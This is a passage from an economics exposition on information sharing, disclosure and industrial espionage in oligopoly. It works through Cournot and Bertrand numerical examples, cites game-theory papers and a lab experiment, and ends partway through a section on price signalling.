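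Without pooling, firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect demand of only 12.5. It predicts that firm 2 will make 4.2 units, and makes 4.4 itself. With pooling, firm 1 knows that firm 2 also expects 13. Its second-order expectation and all higher ones now equal its first-order expectation. Firm 1 no longer expects firm 2 to respond less strongly to the good news than it does, so both firms make 4.33 units.

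To compare profits, we need the average over all possible signals. A firm's expected profit is its average squared output, which is the square of its average output plus the variance of its output. Average output is 4 either way, so only the variance depends on information. Without pooling, a firm makes 4 + 0.2x, where x is its signal's distance from the mean and has a variance of 2. With pooling it makes 4 + (x₁ + x₂)/9, and the sum in brackets has a variance of 6. The information-dependent part of expected profit is

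0.2² × 2 = 0.080 without sharing, and 6/81 = 0.074 with it.

Both firms lose by sharing, even though each gets a better estimate of demand. The expected profit a firm earns by responding to its information equals the covariance of its output with demand, minus the variance of its output, minus the covariance of its output with its rival's. Pooling raises the covariance with demand from 0.200 to 0.222, because two signals track demand better than one, and it lowers the variance slightly. But it also raises the covariance with the rival's output from 0.040 to 0.074, which outweighs both gains. This covariance rises because the correlation between the two outputs goes from 0.5 to 1, so each firm expands exactly when the other does.

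The loss is tiny next to a total profit of about 16, so its sign is more interesting than its size. It shrinks as signals improve. With v at 0.9, the two figures are 0.107 and 0.105, in line with Li's finding that the gap between pooling and not pooling vanishes as the industry's total information grows. Buyers would prefer the firms to share, because pooling raises their expected surplus by 0.028, more than the 0.012 the two firms lose together.

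If only firm 1 shares its signal, its figure falls to 0.056 and firm 2's rises to 0.097. Each firm therefore does better by not sharing, whatever its rival does. In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Gal-Or (1985) lets firms choose how fully to reveal their signals about demand and finds that no sharing is the unique equilibrium. Li reaches the same conclusion for any number of firms with equally precise signals, though when firms can share partially, he proves uniqueness only among symmetric equilibria.

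### When firms set prices

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices at the same time and customers decide how much to buy from each. *Duopoly information equilibrium* (Vives, 1984) compares this with Cournot competition, in which firms set quantities, when demand is uncertain. If the goods are substitutes, concealing information about demand is a dominant strategy (best whatever the rival does) for firms that set quantities, while sharing it is dominant for firms that set prices. If the goods are complements, like printers and ink, the results are reversed.

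Suppose each firm sells θ plus its rival's price minus twice its own price. Its best response is then to charge a quarter of the expected sum of θ and its rival's price. Every term in the series of higher-order expectations is now positive. A firm that expects strong demand raises its price, and raises it further if it thinks its rival expects strong demand too, because it sells more when its rival charges more. The table shows the part of a firm's expected profit that depends on information, with the same signals as before. In the middle row, the firms sell these same differentiated goods but choose quantities instead of prices.

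| Market | Neither shares | Both share | Only this firm shares | Only the rival shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, identical goods | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.097 |
| Quantities, differentiated goods | 0.148 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.183 |
| Prices, differentiated goods | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.132 |

For the price-setters, sharing is more profitable whatever the rival does, and the figure rises by four-fifths when both share. They benefit from both the better estimates and the closer correlation of prices.

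The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would gain from pooling their signals, because correlated outputs reduce profits less when goods compete less closely. But each would gain even more by receiving its rival's signal without sharing its own. An agreement that a firm that withholds its signal doesn't see its rival's would solve the problem. Kirby studies such exchanges and finds that they can benefit firms with uncertain demand and form an equilibrium if costs rise steeply enough with output. Consumers gain as well.

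An antitrust authority would need to know how similar the products are, and whether firms compete on price, before it could infer anything from an exchange of data between competitors. Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the Incentives for Information Sharing*, concluded that competing Cournot firms never all want to share information unless they can cooperate on output afterwards, which suggests that an agreement to share is a sign of a cartel. That inference holds for the top row of the table but not for the other two, where pooling information is profitable without collusion.

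### When the secret is a firm's own cost

Gal-Or (1986), in *Information transmission*, changes the uncertainty from a common demand to each firm's private cost, and both answers reverse.

| What firms choose | Uncertain common demand | Uncertain private costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Conceal | Share |
| Prices | Share | Conceal |

Firms that set quantities have the same reason to share their costs as in the earlier two-firm example, where a rival that knew firm 1's cost produced less when firm 1 had the most to sell. Shapiro adds that an industry-wide association is the only arrangement that no group of firms would leave to form its own.

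When firms compete on price, a firm that discloses its cost gains customers at the wrong time. In an example with the demand from the last table and θ fixed at 12, firm 1's unit cost is 0 or 3 with equal chance, and firm 2's is 0. If firm 2 does not know firm 1's cost, it charges 4.2. If it knows, it charges 4 when that cost is low and 4.4 when it is high. Disclosure therefore sends customers to firm 1 when its cost is high and its margin narrow, and takes them away when its margin is wide. Firm 1's average profit falls from 22.91 to 22.76.

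Raith's general model of 1996, which covers most of the earlier ones as special cases, explains firms' incentives to share information better than the distinction between secrets about demand and secrets about costs does. In the model, as Currarini and Feri describe it in their survey *Information sharing in oligopoly*, a firm that discloses its signal may inform its rivals about their own profits. This helps the firm if its actions and its rivals' reinforce each other and hurts it if they offset each other. Disclosure may also inform rivals about the firm's profits, which always helps the firm.

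When a firm shares a signal about common demand, its rivals learn about their own profits and about what the firm is likely to do. If rivals already know their own costs perfectly, a signal about the firm's cost tells them only what the firm is likely to do. This is why quantity-setters share cost data even if their costs are closely correlated. The result depends on how precisely each firm already knows its own profit conditions, which happened to match the distinction between demand and cost in the early models. Price competition with uncertain costs is an exception, because a firm's cost multiplies its rival's price in the profit formula. Whether firms should share in that case can even depend on how many there are.

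### Would the firms tell the truth?

So far we have assumed that the reports are true. In the earlier Cournot market, the price is 12 minus total output, and firm 1's cost is 0 or 3. If its cost is 3 and firm 2 knows it, firm 1 makes 2 units and earns 4. If firm 1 instead claims a cost of 0 and firm 2 believes it, firm 2 cuts its output from 5 to 4, and firm 1 makes 2.5 units and earns 6.25. Firm 1 would therefore claim a cost of 0 whether its cost was 0 or 3, so firm 2 has no reason to believe the claim.

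Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) explain in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* that Ziv (1993) raised a problem for the whole literature, which is that firms may lie to each other about their costs. Outside auditors do not check firms' internal cost accounts, and a contract that punished lying to a competitor might itself break antitrust law. Ziv's remedy was to make it costly to claim low costs, so that only a firm that truly had them would find the claim worth making. Goltsman and Pavlov ask what firms can achieve with free, uncheckable messages. They prove that any fixed number of rounds of such messages conveys nothing if firms' costs are independent, every type of firm produces something, and the price falls linearly with the rival's output.

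A mediator can sometimes make information sharing work. In one example, the price is 3 minus total output, and each firm can produce at most 0.9. Each firm's cost is either 0 or 2, with a 0.7 chance of the low cost. A low-cost firm always produces 0.9, whatever it hears. If the firms announce their costs openly, a high-cost firm expects to earn 0.035 by telling the truth and 0.069 by claiming a low cost, because a high-cost rival that believes the claim cuts its output from 0.33 to 0.05.

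The firms could instead report privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. Falsely reporting low costs still leads a high-cost rival to produce less, but it also means the mediator will say nothing, so the liar must choose its output without knowing whether the rival will make 0.9 or 0.05. This uncertainty lowers the value of lying to 0.032, just below the value of honesty. The scheme works because what a firm learns about its rival depends on what it reports about itself. Goltsman and Pavlov suggest that this gives trade associations an innocent reason to circulate only aggregate figures. With enough firms, the scheme needs no mediator.

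*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) finds that price-setting firms with private costs cannot communicate at all through a mediator. Low-cost and high-cost firms both want the rival's price to be high, and the low-cost firm wants it more, as the example with prices of 4 and 4.4 showed. Communication is sometimes possible when the private information is about each firm's own demand, because a firm with strong demand values a high rival price more than one with weak demand. It becomes harder as the number of firms grows or as their prices respond more strongly to each other.

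The standard model also assumes it is common knowledge which firms have shared. Suppose both firms in the noisy-signal market read both signals, but each wrongly assumes that its rival has seen only its own. Each then underestimates how closely the rival's output will follow its own, and the information-dependent part of profit is 0.070, compared with 0.074 when both know that the signals are pooled. A well-run platform prevents this. In the model of *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (2026), a firm may or may not detect a demand shock. If both firms have joined the platform and either detects the shock, it becomes common knowledge. If neither does, both know that too, and they have the same estimate.

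### Disclosure after the news arrives

A firm that promises to share its signal may regret the promise once it sees the signal. Suppose instead that each firm sees its signal before deciding whether to share it, and can prove whatever it shares.

If firm 1 in the Cournot market with private costs can prove that its cost is low, it publishes the proof, because firm 2 will then cut its output. A high-cost firm would rather keep quiet. But firm 2 knows that a low-cost firm would have published, so it infers from silence that firm 1's cost is high and makes 5 units, just as it would if it had seen the accounts. Goltsman and Pavlov credit the general version of this unravelling argument to Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, who showed that under standard conditions firms reveal all their cost information.

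The argument works only if firm 2 is sure that firm 1 has information to disclose. If firm 1 might have none, it can conceal bad news by staying silent, because firm 2 can't tell whether it is hiding something or knows nothing. Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, study this case with a common demand that is either low or high. Each firm learns the demand with some probability and can prove what it has learned, but it can't prove that it has learned nothing.

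Usually a quantity-setter discloses low demand, to discourage its rival, and conceals high demand. A price-setter does the opposite, because it wants the rival to charge more. But disclosure also changes the rival's second-order beliefs. A rival that sees proof of high demand also learns that the firm knows demand is high and will produce a lot. This can discourage the rival, which gives a quantity-setter a reason to disclose high demand.

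The second-order effect can outweigh the direct effect of sharing information about demand. Suppose demand is very likely to be low, and firm 2 almost always learns its level while firm 1 seldom does. If firm 1 stays silent, firm 2 assumes that firm 1 is uninformed and pessimistic and will produce little. If firm 1 proves that demand is high, firm 2 learns little about demand, which it probably knew already, but it now expects firm 1 to produce much more, so it cuts its own output. In equilibrium, firm 1 therefore reveals only high demand and firm 2 reveals only low demand.

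### An experiment with 210 students

Jansen and Pollak tested these predictions at the University of Cologne with 210 students, mostly from business and economics, assigning 30 to each of seven treatments. Participants first played 20 rounds of the market in which both sides knew the demand. In the next 50 rounds, a participant who had learned the demand chose whether to disclose it. In the final round, participants chose a disclosure rule before learning anything. The software changed their opponents every round to discourage collusion.

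The demand parameter was 240 or 300. With identical goods and full information, the equilibrium outputs are 80 and 100, and participants came fairly close, averaging 86 to 88 and 108 to 114. In the 50 main rounds, firm 2 learned the demand with probability 0.9 in every treatment.

| Treatment | Low demand disclosed | High demand disclosed | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, only firm 2 can be informed | 97.8% | 46.4% | Low only |
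| Quantities, both firms usually informed | 85.5% | 56.1% | Low only |
| Quantities, differentiated goods, only firm 2 can be informed | 81.8% | 13.6% | Low only |
| Prices, only firm 2 can be informed | 38.9% | 94.7% | High only |
| Prices, both firms usually informed | 41.9% | 84.5% | High only |
| Quantities, low demand 90% likely: firm 2 | 84.7% | 32.6% | Low only |
| Quantities, low demand 90% likely: firm 1, seldom informed | 93.5% | 36.6% | High only |

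The remaining treatment, in which firm 1 was seldom informed but the two demand levels were equally likely, also matched the prediction. Participants understood that a disclosure changes what the rival believes about demand, and they switched from hiding good news to hiding bad news when they set prices instead of quantities. They disclosed more than the theory predicts, which Jansen and Pollak suggest may come from a dislike of deceiving people. When both firms were usually informed, participants who hid high demand used their advantage, producing 108.0 on average, compared with 101.8 when both sides knew that demand was high.

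In the last row, Firm 1 should have revealed only high demand but did nearly the reverse. In the final round, ten of the fifteen people in that role chose to disclose only low demand, and two chose the equilibrium rule. Jansen and Pollak found no evidence that participants understood what a disclosure reveals about their own conduct, which is the step that requires a second-order belief.

The conclusion may be right, but the experiment gave participants little reason to take that step. If everyone else plays the equilibrium, a firm 1 that knows demand is high earns 10,000 points by disclosing it and about 9,784 by hiding it. At 23,000 points to the euro, the difference is worth about one cent. If demand is low, firm 1 gains an average of 14 points by hiding it. In the first treatment, a firm 2 that knows demand is low earns 6,400 points by disclosing it and about 5,030 by hiding it. If demand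 is high, firm 2 gains less than 200 points by hiding it. These incentives fit the behaviour in the top row, where nearly everybody disclosed bad news and only about half the good news stayed hidden. Participants may have followed the large incentives and ignored the small ones, even if they had no particular difficulty with second-order beliefs.

### Which firms share with which?

When an industry has more than two firms, a firm can share information with some rivals and not others. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* considers a Cournot market where a firm that withholds its signal loses access to the signals the others pool. It finds that full sharing can then be an equilibrium. Adding firms widens the range of noise levels in the signals at which this holds, because a firm that leaves a larger pool loses access to more signals.

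In the noisy-signal market, for example, with identical goods and v at 0.5, two, three or four firms cannot sustain the pool. With five, each member's information-dependent profit is 0.02315, and a firm that leaves while the other four keep sharing gets 0.02296, so everyone stays. But each would get 0.03125 if none of the five shared. Full sharing can therefore be an equilibrium even when every firm would earn more without it.

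Firms can also make deals in pairs. Currarini and Feri (2021), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, suppose that total demand is the sum of independent pieces, that each firm observes one piece without error, and that any two firms can agree to swap what they observe. They look for pairwise stable networks of agreements, in which no firm wants to cancel an agreement and no two firms want to add one. A piece of information that k firms know is worth 1/(k + 1)² to each of them, in suitable units, so it loses value as more firms learn it.

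Two firms will not swap information, since each would exchange a private piece worth 1/4 for two shared pieces worth 1/9 each. In a group of three where everyone shares, however, no firm wants to cancel a single agreement. Its own piece would rise in value from 1/16 to 1/9, but that gain is smaller than the 1/16 it would lose by giving up the other firm's piece. Larger groups are stable too, and several can coexist if their sizes differ enough. For example, an industry of eight could split into a group of three and a group of five. A member of the smaller group would refuse to share with a member of the larger one, because five firms already know the information it would receive.

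Pairwise stability is a weak test, though, because it lets a firm cancel only one agreement at a time. Each member of the group of three earns 3/16 from its information. It would earn 1/4 if it cancelled both agreements at once, so a firm that can resign from the group will do so. The same is true of a group of any size in this model.

The groups are more stable when the firms' signals are correlated. Two firms that share their signals then also learn something about what the firms outside the group have seen, and so about what those firms will produce, while the outsiders learn nothing in return. In an example from Currarini and Feri's survey, four firms sell identical goods, and three of them share information without the fourth. If the correlation between signals is above 0.71, no member wants to leave, even by cancelling all its agreements. The fourth firm would like to join, but the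 three refuse because they can already guess most of what it knows.

Some firms' information is also worth more than others'. When some pieces of demand vary more than others, the 2021 paper finds stable networks with a core and a periphery. The firms that observe the most variable pieces form the core and share with everybody, while the rest share with the core and perhaps a few neighbours. Firms pass on only what they have observed themselves, so a peripheral firm learns from the core firms what they observed, but not what other peripheral firms told them.

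## What changes when a firm learns its rival's information in secret?

Firms that pool data through a trade association know what information their rivals have received. A firm that commissions its own market study, or pays a rival's employee for information, can keep its rivals from knowing what it has learned. It may hide that it has learned anything, or reveal that it has a source but hide how accurate the source is. It may also hide that it can see a rival's price before setting its own. Rivals act on what they believe the firm knows, and sometimes the firm would earn more if they knew what it actually knows.

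### Buying information in secret

In most models of firms that buy market research, the firms decide how much to learn, see each other's decisions, and then choose their outputs. In *Secret information acquisition in Cournot markets*, Hauk and Hurkens (2001) drop the assumption that firms can see how much research their rivals do, and find that firms then do less of it. In an earlier draft, Hauk and Hurkens (1997) call the usual assumption unrealistic. A firm might be able to prove how good its research is only by publishing the results, which would give them to its rivals.

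In the earlier Cournot market, production costs nothing, and the price is equally likely to be 15 minus total output or 9 minus total output. Firm 1 knows which, and firm 2 can buy a study to find out. As before, and not counting what it pays for the study, firm 2 earns an average of 16 without this information and 17 if it has the information and firm 1 knows that it does.

If firm 2 buys the study secretly, firm 1 still expects an ignorant rival and produces 5.5 when demand is high and 2.5 when it is low. Firm 2's best responses are 4.75 and 3.25, which earn it an average profit of 16.56. The study is worth 1 to firm 2 if firm 1 knows about it, but only 0.56 if firm 1 does not. When firm 1 knows about the study, it varies its output less with demand, so firm 2 can profitably produce more when demand is high.

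Now suppose the study costs 0.8 and either firm can buy it. If the firms can see each other's purchases, both buy. If they can't, there is an equilibrium in which both buy, and there are others in which only one does. The study is worth 1 to firm 2 if firm 1 believes that firm 2 has it, but only 0.56 if firm 1 believes that firm 2 doesn't. Firm 2 therefore buys the study in the first case and not in the second, so firm 1's belief is correct either way. Hauk and Hurkens use a market of this kind to correct Ponssard's earlier claim that secrecy makes no difference when firms learn either everything or nothing.

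The effect of secrecy is clearer when firms can choose how much to learn. In the earlier market with noisy signals, demand has a variance of 1. Suppose a firm that buys m customer surveys gets a signal whose noise has variance 1/m, so the signal's reliability v is m/(m + 1). Each survey costs 0.01, and firms can buy fractions of a survey.

The part of a firm's profit that depends on information is a²v, where a is the fraction of any revision in its demand forecast that it turns into extra output. In equilibrium a is 1/(2 + v), as before. If firm 1 does more research in secret, firm 2 does not change how it responds to its own signal, so firm 1's a stays the same. A small increase in v is then worth a², and firm 1 buys surveys until

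1/(2 + v)² = 0.01/(1 − v)²,

where the right-hand side is the cost of a little more reliability. The solution is v = 0.727, or 2.67 surveys.

If firm 2 can see the extra research, it expects firm 1 to respond more strongly to demand, so it responds less strongly to its own signal. Firm 1 can then raise its a. This strategic effect, which secrecy removes, makes research more valuable. When research is visible, each firm buys 3.19 surveys, which gives v = 0.761.

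Both firms earn more when their research is secret than when it is open. The part of each firm's profit that depends on information, after research costs, is 0.071 when research is secret and 0.068 when it is open. Yet each firm would want to reveal how much research it had done if it could prove it, because it would gain from its rival's weaker response. Hauk and Hurkens call this a kind of prisoner's dilemma and suggest that firms that meet repeatedly may agree to keep their research secret.

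The difference matters to a government that taxes or subsidises research. If firms choose output for profit and keep their signals private, the sum of buyers' gains and firms' profits in this market is highest at 3.03 surveys per firm. A regulator who assumed that firms watch each other's research would expect them to buy too many surveys and would tax research. But firms that research in secret buy too few, so the regulator should subsidise them. At other survey costs, the regulator may be right to tax or subsidise but set the tax too high or the subsidy too low. The error shrinks as the number of firms grows, because each firm's research then has little influence on the others.

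Secrecy can also lead a player to learn too much. Hauk and Hurkens borrow an example from Levine and Ponssard in which one of two states occurs, with chances of 40 and 60 per cent, and player 2 tries to match it. Player 1 can play safe and get 2, or take a risk and get 3 if player 2 matches the state and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 4 for a match and 2 for a miss if player 1 plays safe, but only 1 and 0 if player 1 takes the risk.

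If player 2 does not know the state, it can match it at most 60 per cent of the time. The risky option is then worth 1.8 to player 1, who plays safe, and player 2 earns 3.2. If player 1 could see whether player 2 had looked at the state, player 2 would choose not to look. But if player 2 can look in secret, it will, because looking would raise its payoff from 3.2 to 4 if player 1 played safe. Player 1 anticipates this and takes the risk, so player 2 earns 1, which is 2.2 less than it would earn if it could prove that it had not looked.

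### Spies of known and unknown accuracy

A firm may know that a competitor has a spy without knowing how good the spy is. Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano (2014), in *Entry and espionage with noisy signals*, study a monopolist that can expand its capacity to keep a potential entrant out. The entrant cannot see whether the monopolist has expanded, but its intelligence system reports this with some accuracy.

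The payoffs below have the same structure as those in Barrachina Monfort's 2012 thesis, *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage*, which contains an early version of the model. The incumbent's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent expands | 2, −10 | 4, 0 |
| Incumbent does not expand | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

The incumbent most wants to save its money and have the entrant stay away. The entrant wants to enter only if the incumbent has not expanded. If both firms know how accurate the spy is, the equilibrium is as follows.

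| Spy's accuracy | Chance that the incumbent expands | Chance of entry | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50% | 75% | 2.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 66% | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| Just under 66.7% | 33% | 56% | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 80% | 25% | 3.68 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 0 |

The incumbent gains whenever the entrant's spy becomes more accurate, while the entrant's profit rises at first and then collapses. When the spy is right more than two-thirds of the time, the incumbent expands most of the time because it knows that the entrant will probably detect a failure to expand. If the spy is right 80 per cent of the time, the incumbent expands 80 per cent of the time. A report that it has not expanded is then as likely to be wrong as right, so the entrant expects no profit from acting on it. With a perfect spy, the incumbent can show the entrant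 that it has expanded, and the entrant always stays out.

If the incumbent can see what spy the entrant chooses, the entrant with these payoffs should never pick one more than two-thirds accurate, even if better ones cost little more. Barrachina Monfort finds that if the incumbent cannot see the choice, and accuracy is fairly cheap but not free, the entrant cannot settle on any single accuracy in equilibrium and has to randomize. If the incumbent were sure that the entrant had a perfect spy, it would always expand, and the entrant would have no reason to pay for a report it could predict. But if the entrant stopped paying, the incumbent could stop expanding.

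The results change again when only the entrant knows how good its spy is. Suppose the incumbent thinks any accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent is equally likely. With the payoffs above, it expands 61 per cent of the time. The entrant ignores the reports and stays out if its spy is less than 61 per cent accurate, and follows them if the spy is better than that. Its profit then rises steadily with accuracy, reaching 3.92 with a perfect spy, which was worth nothing when the incumbent knew it was perfect.

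The incumbent's average profit is now 3.69, compared with 2.50 if both firms know there is no spy. With the same expectation about the spy's accuracy, it earns 6.35 if the entrant's spy is actually useless and only 2.43 if the spy is perfect. The entrant with the useless spy stays out because it knows that the incumbent, fearing a good spy, has probably expanded. The incumbent therefore profits from expecting the entrant to have a good spy, which fits the finding by Barrachina and colleagues that the incumbent does better when the expected accuracy is high.

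A spy can also report on the incumbent's costs. In another model in the thesis, the incumbent has tried to lower its production cost, and entry is profitable only if the attempt failed. The entrant sees the incumbent's price and the spy's noisy report on its cost. A high-cost incumbent may imitate the price of a low-cost one, so that the entrant cannot infer the cost from the price. Without a spy, as in the classic version by Milgrom and Roberts, an entrant that sees such a price stays out, but a moderately accurate spy gives it a reason to enter.

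For example, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the incumbent's cost is high, and the entrant gains 1 by entering against a high-cost incumbent and loses 1 against a low-cost one. Without a spy, the entrant stays out. With a spy that is right 80 per cent of the time, it enters whenever the report is "high cost", which happens 44 per cent of the time. Spying therefore increases competition, but in 12 of every 44 entries the cost is actually low and the entrant loses money. If the spy is very accurate, a high-cost incumbent stops imitating a low-cost one and charges its own monopoly price, because the entrant will probably discover its cost anyway.

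### Seeing a rival's price first

A spy who reports a rival's price before the firm sets its own changes the order of play. *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals’ Play under Incomplete Information* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2019) studies such spying between two firms that sell substitutes and have private costs. The firm with the spy becomes a follower, and its target becomes a price leader if it knows about the spy. The same economists' 2016 draft, *To spy or not to (fire the) spy*, also covers a target that does not know about the spy.

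In the price-setting market from the last section, each firm's sales equal 12 plus its rival's price minus twice its own price. Firm 1's cost is 0 or 3 with equal probability, and firm 2's is 0. Suppose firm 2 has a spy in firm 1's pricing department.

| Situation | Firm 1's price (low cost; high cost) | Firm 2's price (low cost; high cost) | Firm 1's profit (low cost; high cost) | Firm 2's average profit |
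|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spy | 4.05; 5.55 | 4.20; 4.20 | 32.81; 13.01 | 35.28 |
| Firm 1 is unaware of the spy | 4.05; 5.55 | 4.01; 4.39 | 32.05; 13.48 | 35.35 |
| The spy is common knowledge | 4.29; 5.79 | 4.07; 4.45 | 32.14; 13.58 | 36.35 |

The secret spy raises firm 2's profit by 0.07, and the spy everybody knows about raises it by 1.07. If firm 1 is unaware of the spy, firm 2 merely fits its price better to firm 1's. If firm 1 knows that firm 2 will see and follow its price, firm 1 has a reason to charge more, and firm 2 gains from the higher price. Firm 2 would therefore like firm 1 to find out about the spy.

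In this example, secret spying leaves the firms' average prices unchanged at 4.80 and 4.20, but spying that firm 1 knows about raises them to 5.04 and 4.26. Customers would therefore prefer firm 1 not to find out about the spying. Fan and colleagues call known spying quasi-collusive and suggest that antitrust authorities should watch for it.

When firms choose outputs instead of prices, firm 2's interest is the opposite. In the Cournot market where firm 1's cost is 0 or 3, firm 2 earns 20.25 on average if it doesn't see firm 1's output and 20.39 if it sees it secretly. If firm 1 knows that firm 2 will see its output, it makes 6 or 3 units instead of 3.75 or 2.25, so firm 2 has to cut back and its average profit falls to 14.63. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the value of the information could ever outweigh this loss under Cournot competition, but in this market the loss is much larger.

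Firm 1's leadership survives even if the spy sometimes misreads its price slightly, because firm 2 doesn't know firm 1's cost, so it can't predict the price and has to rely on the report. If firm 2 knew the cost, it could work out the price firm 1 ought to charge and would dismiss any unexpected report as a misreading. Firm 1 would then gain nothing by raising its price. Kyle Bagwell made this argument about leadership in general in 1995.

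In the example, a low-cost firm 1 loses from known spying, earning 32.14 instead of 32.81, because the spy reveals its low price and firm 2 responds by lowering its own. Firm 1 could try to avoid this by waiting to set its price until firm 2 has set its own. But if firm 1 waits only when its cost is low, firm 2 can infer from the delay that the cost is low. Both firms then charge 4, and firm 1 earns 32, less than the 32.14 it earns when spied on.

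Fan and colleagues prove that delay fails for any range of costs, through the same kind of unravelling that makes firms disclose costs they can prove. The unravelling starts with the highest-cost type that might delay, which would do better to show its price. Dismissing the spy fails for the same reason, since firm 2 would ask why firm 1 had dismissed the spy.

Firm 1 could instead recruit the spy. Suppose firm 2 knows that its spy may be working for firm 1. A disloyal spy reports a high price to persuade firm 2 to charge more, while firm 1 secretly sets a different one. Firm 2 can therefore trust only reports of a low price. The rarer high prices are, the more it should doubt a report of one. In one of the paper's examples, the spy has only a 2.6 per cent chance of being disloyal, but firm 1 has only a 4 per cent chance of having a high cost. By Bayes' rule, a report of the high-cost price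 then has a 40 per cent chance of coming from a disloyal spy.

Fan and colleagues find two equilibria of this kind, and neither is fully satisfactory. In the first, the risk of disloyalty weakens firm 1's price leadership, and the effect disappears smoothly as the risk goes to zero. But this equilibrium fails a standard test, the intuitive criterion, under which firm 2 should believe an unexpected report if firm 1 could gain from it only when the report is honest. The second equilibrium passes the test, but oddly, even a one-in-a-million chance of disloyalty changes prices noticeably. It can also make firm 1's average price higher than it would be with a spy known to be loyal. In the example with the 2.6 per cent chance, the increase is less than a tenth of one per cent, which is too small to be a concern.

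### When firms are unsure who can see what

In the pricing example, firm 1 either knew about the spy or did not suspect one. Real firms may be less sure. A firm may think its plans are safe but wonder whether its rival thinks so too. In *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2022) ask what happens when players have doubts of any order about whether one player can see another's action, while payoffs remain common knowledge.

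Suppose two firms must each adopt one of two technical standards, and their products are worthless unless compatible with each other. Firm 1 prefers standard A and firm 2 prefers B.

| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts A | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Firm 1 chooses a standard first and cannot change it later. If it is common knowledge that firm 2 will see the choice, firm 2 will match it, so firm 1 picks A. If it is common knowledge that firm 2 will not see the choice, either firm could reasonably pick either standard, because each standard is a best response to a rival that adopts it.

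Now suppose firm 2 will not see the choice, but this is not common knowledge between the firms. There are four possible types.

| Type | Belief | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, trusting | Takes it as common knowledge that firm 2 will see its choice | A |
| Firm 2, one step up | Sees nothing, but thinks it faces the trusting firm 1 | A |
| Firm 1, two steps up | Knows its choice is hidden, but thinks it faces the firm 2 in the row above | A |
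| Firm 2, three steps up | Sees nothing, but thinks it faces the firm 1 in the row above | A |

If the real firms are the last two types, both know that the choice is hidden, and each knows that the other knows. Adopting A is still the only rational choice for each, because each expects the other to adopt it. Adding rows to the table would not change this, since firm 1 gets its preferred standard for any finite number of levels of shared knowledge that the choice is hidden. B becomes defensible again only if the hidden choice is common knowledge or the chain of beliefs never reaches the trusting type.

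The types in the table are certain of who they face, but the argument still holds if they have some doubt. If firm 1 adopts A, its expected payoff is at least 4 times the chance it assigns to being watched, even if a firm 2 that isn't watching would certainly adopt B. Adopting B earns it at most 2, so A is its only rational choice once that chance exceeds one half. In the later steps of the argument, firm 2 adopts A if it thinks the chance that firm 1 has done so is above two-thirds, and firm 1 adopts A if it thinks the chance that firm 2 will is above one-third.

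Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that this first-mover advantage holds for almost all belief hierarchies, meaning that every hierarchy has others arbitrarily close to it for which A is the only rational choice and remains so after any small enough change in beliefs. The proof requires common knowledge that firm 1 cannot see firm 2's choice. If each firm might be able to see the other's choice, a chain of beliefs can also start from a firm 2 that expects to lead, and that chain ends at B. Even then, some outcomes are ruled out. If it were common knowledge that choices are hidden, the firms could coordinate on a third standard that both liked less than A and B, but almost no nearby hierarchy would make that standard the only rational choice.

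Weinstein and Yildiz's structure theorem shows that doubts about payoffs can start a chain of reasoning about rivals' beliefs from any action. Doubts about whether rivals observe each other's actions start one only from the action a firm would choose as leader, so an analyst who is confident about the payoffs can still make a prediction. Penta and Zuazo-Garin caution that real players may be unsure about both payoffs and observation, in which case more outcomes may remain possible.

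The result is compatible with Bagwell's argument that a small error in observation eliminates the advantage of moving first, because the two models involve different kinds of doubt. In Bagwell's model, the follower always sees a noisy report that any action could have produced. In the standards game, firm 2 either sees the choice perfectly or sees nothing, and the firms are unsure which. The theorem also requires that the leader's preferred outcome be an equilibrium when the firms choose simultaneously, as A is here. The pricing market does not meet this condition, because if firm 1 knew that firm 2 would charge 4.07 regardless, it would cut its own price below 4.29. The theorem therefore does not imply that a price-setter gains from a remote suspicion that somebody has a spy.

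Experiments with games like the standards game fit the prediction fairly well. Penta and Zuazo-Garin cite a 1993 study by Cooper and colleagues in which about 62 per cent of players in firm 1's position and 65 per cent of those in firm 2's chose their own favourite when they moved simultaneously. When the player in firm 1's position chose first, but the other player could not see the choice, the shares were 88 and 30 per cent. If players are paired at random, this change raises the rate of successful coordination from about 46 to 65 per cent. The players may have used the order of moves as a convenient way to decide who gives in, without working through a chain of beliefs. Penta and Zuazo-Garin claim only that people behave as if they reasoned as the theorem describes.

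## What happens when firms infer each other's information from prices?

A firm can see its rival's price once it is posted. By then it is too late to respond in the same period, but the price is evidence of the rival's costs, which will affect what the rival charges next. The rival knows this, so it chooses today's price partly to influence the firm's beliefs about those costs, a practice economists call signalling.

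### Two periods and a hidden cost

In the earlier price-setting market, each firm sells 12 plus its rival's price minus twice its own. Suppose firm 2's cost is 0 and firm 1's is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. The firms compete twice, and firm 1's cost is the same both times. Each firm sees the other's first price before setting its second.

In the second period, firm 2 charges 4 if it believes firm 1's cost is low and 4.07 if it believes the cost is high. Firm 1 sells more when firm 2 charges more, so it wants to look like a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm 1 that convinced firm 2 its cost was high would earn 32.27 in the second period instead of 32.

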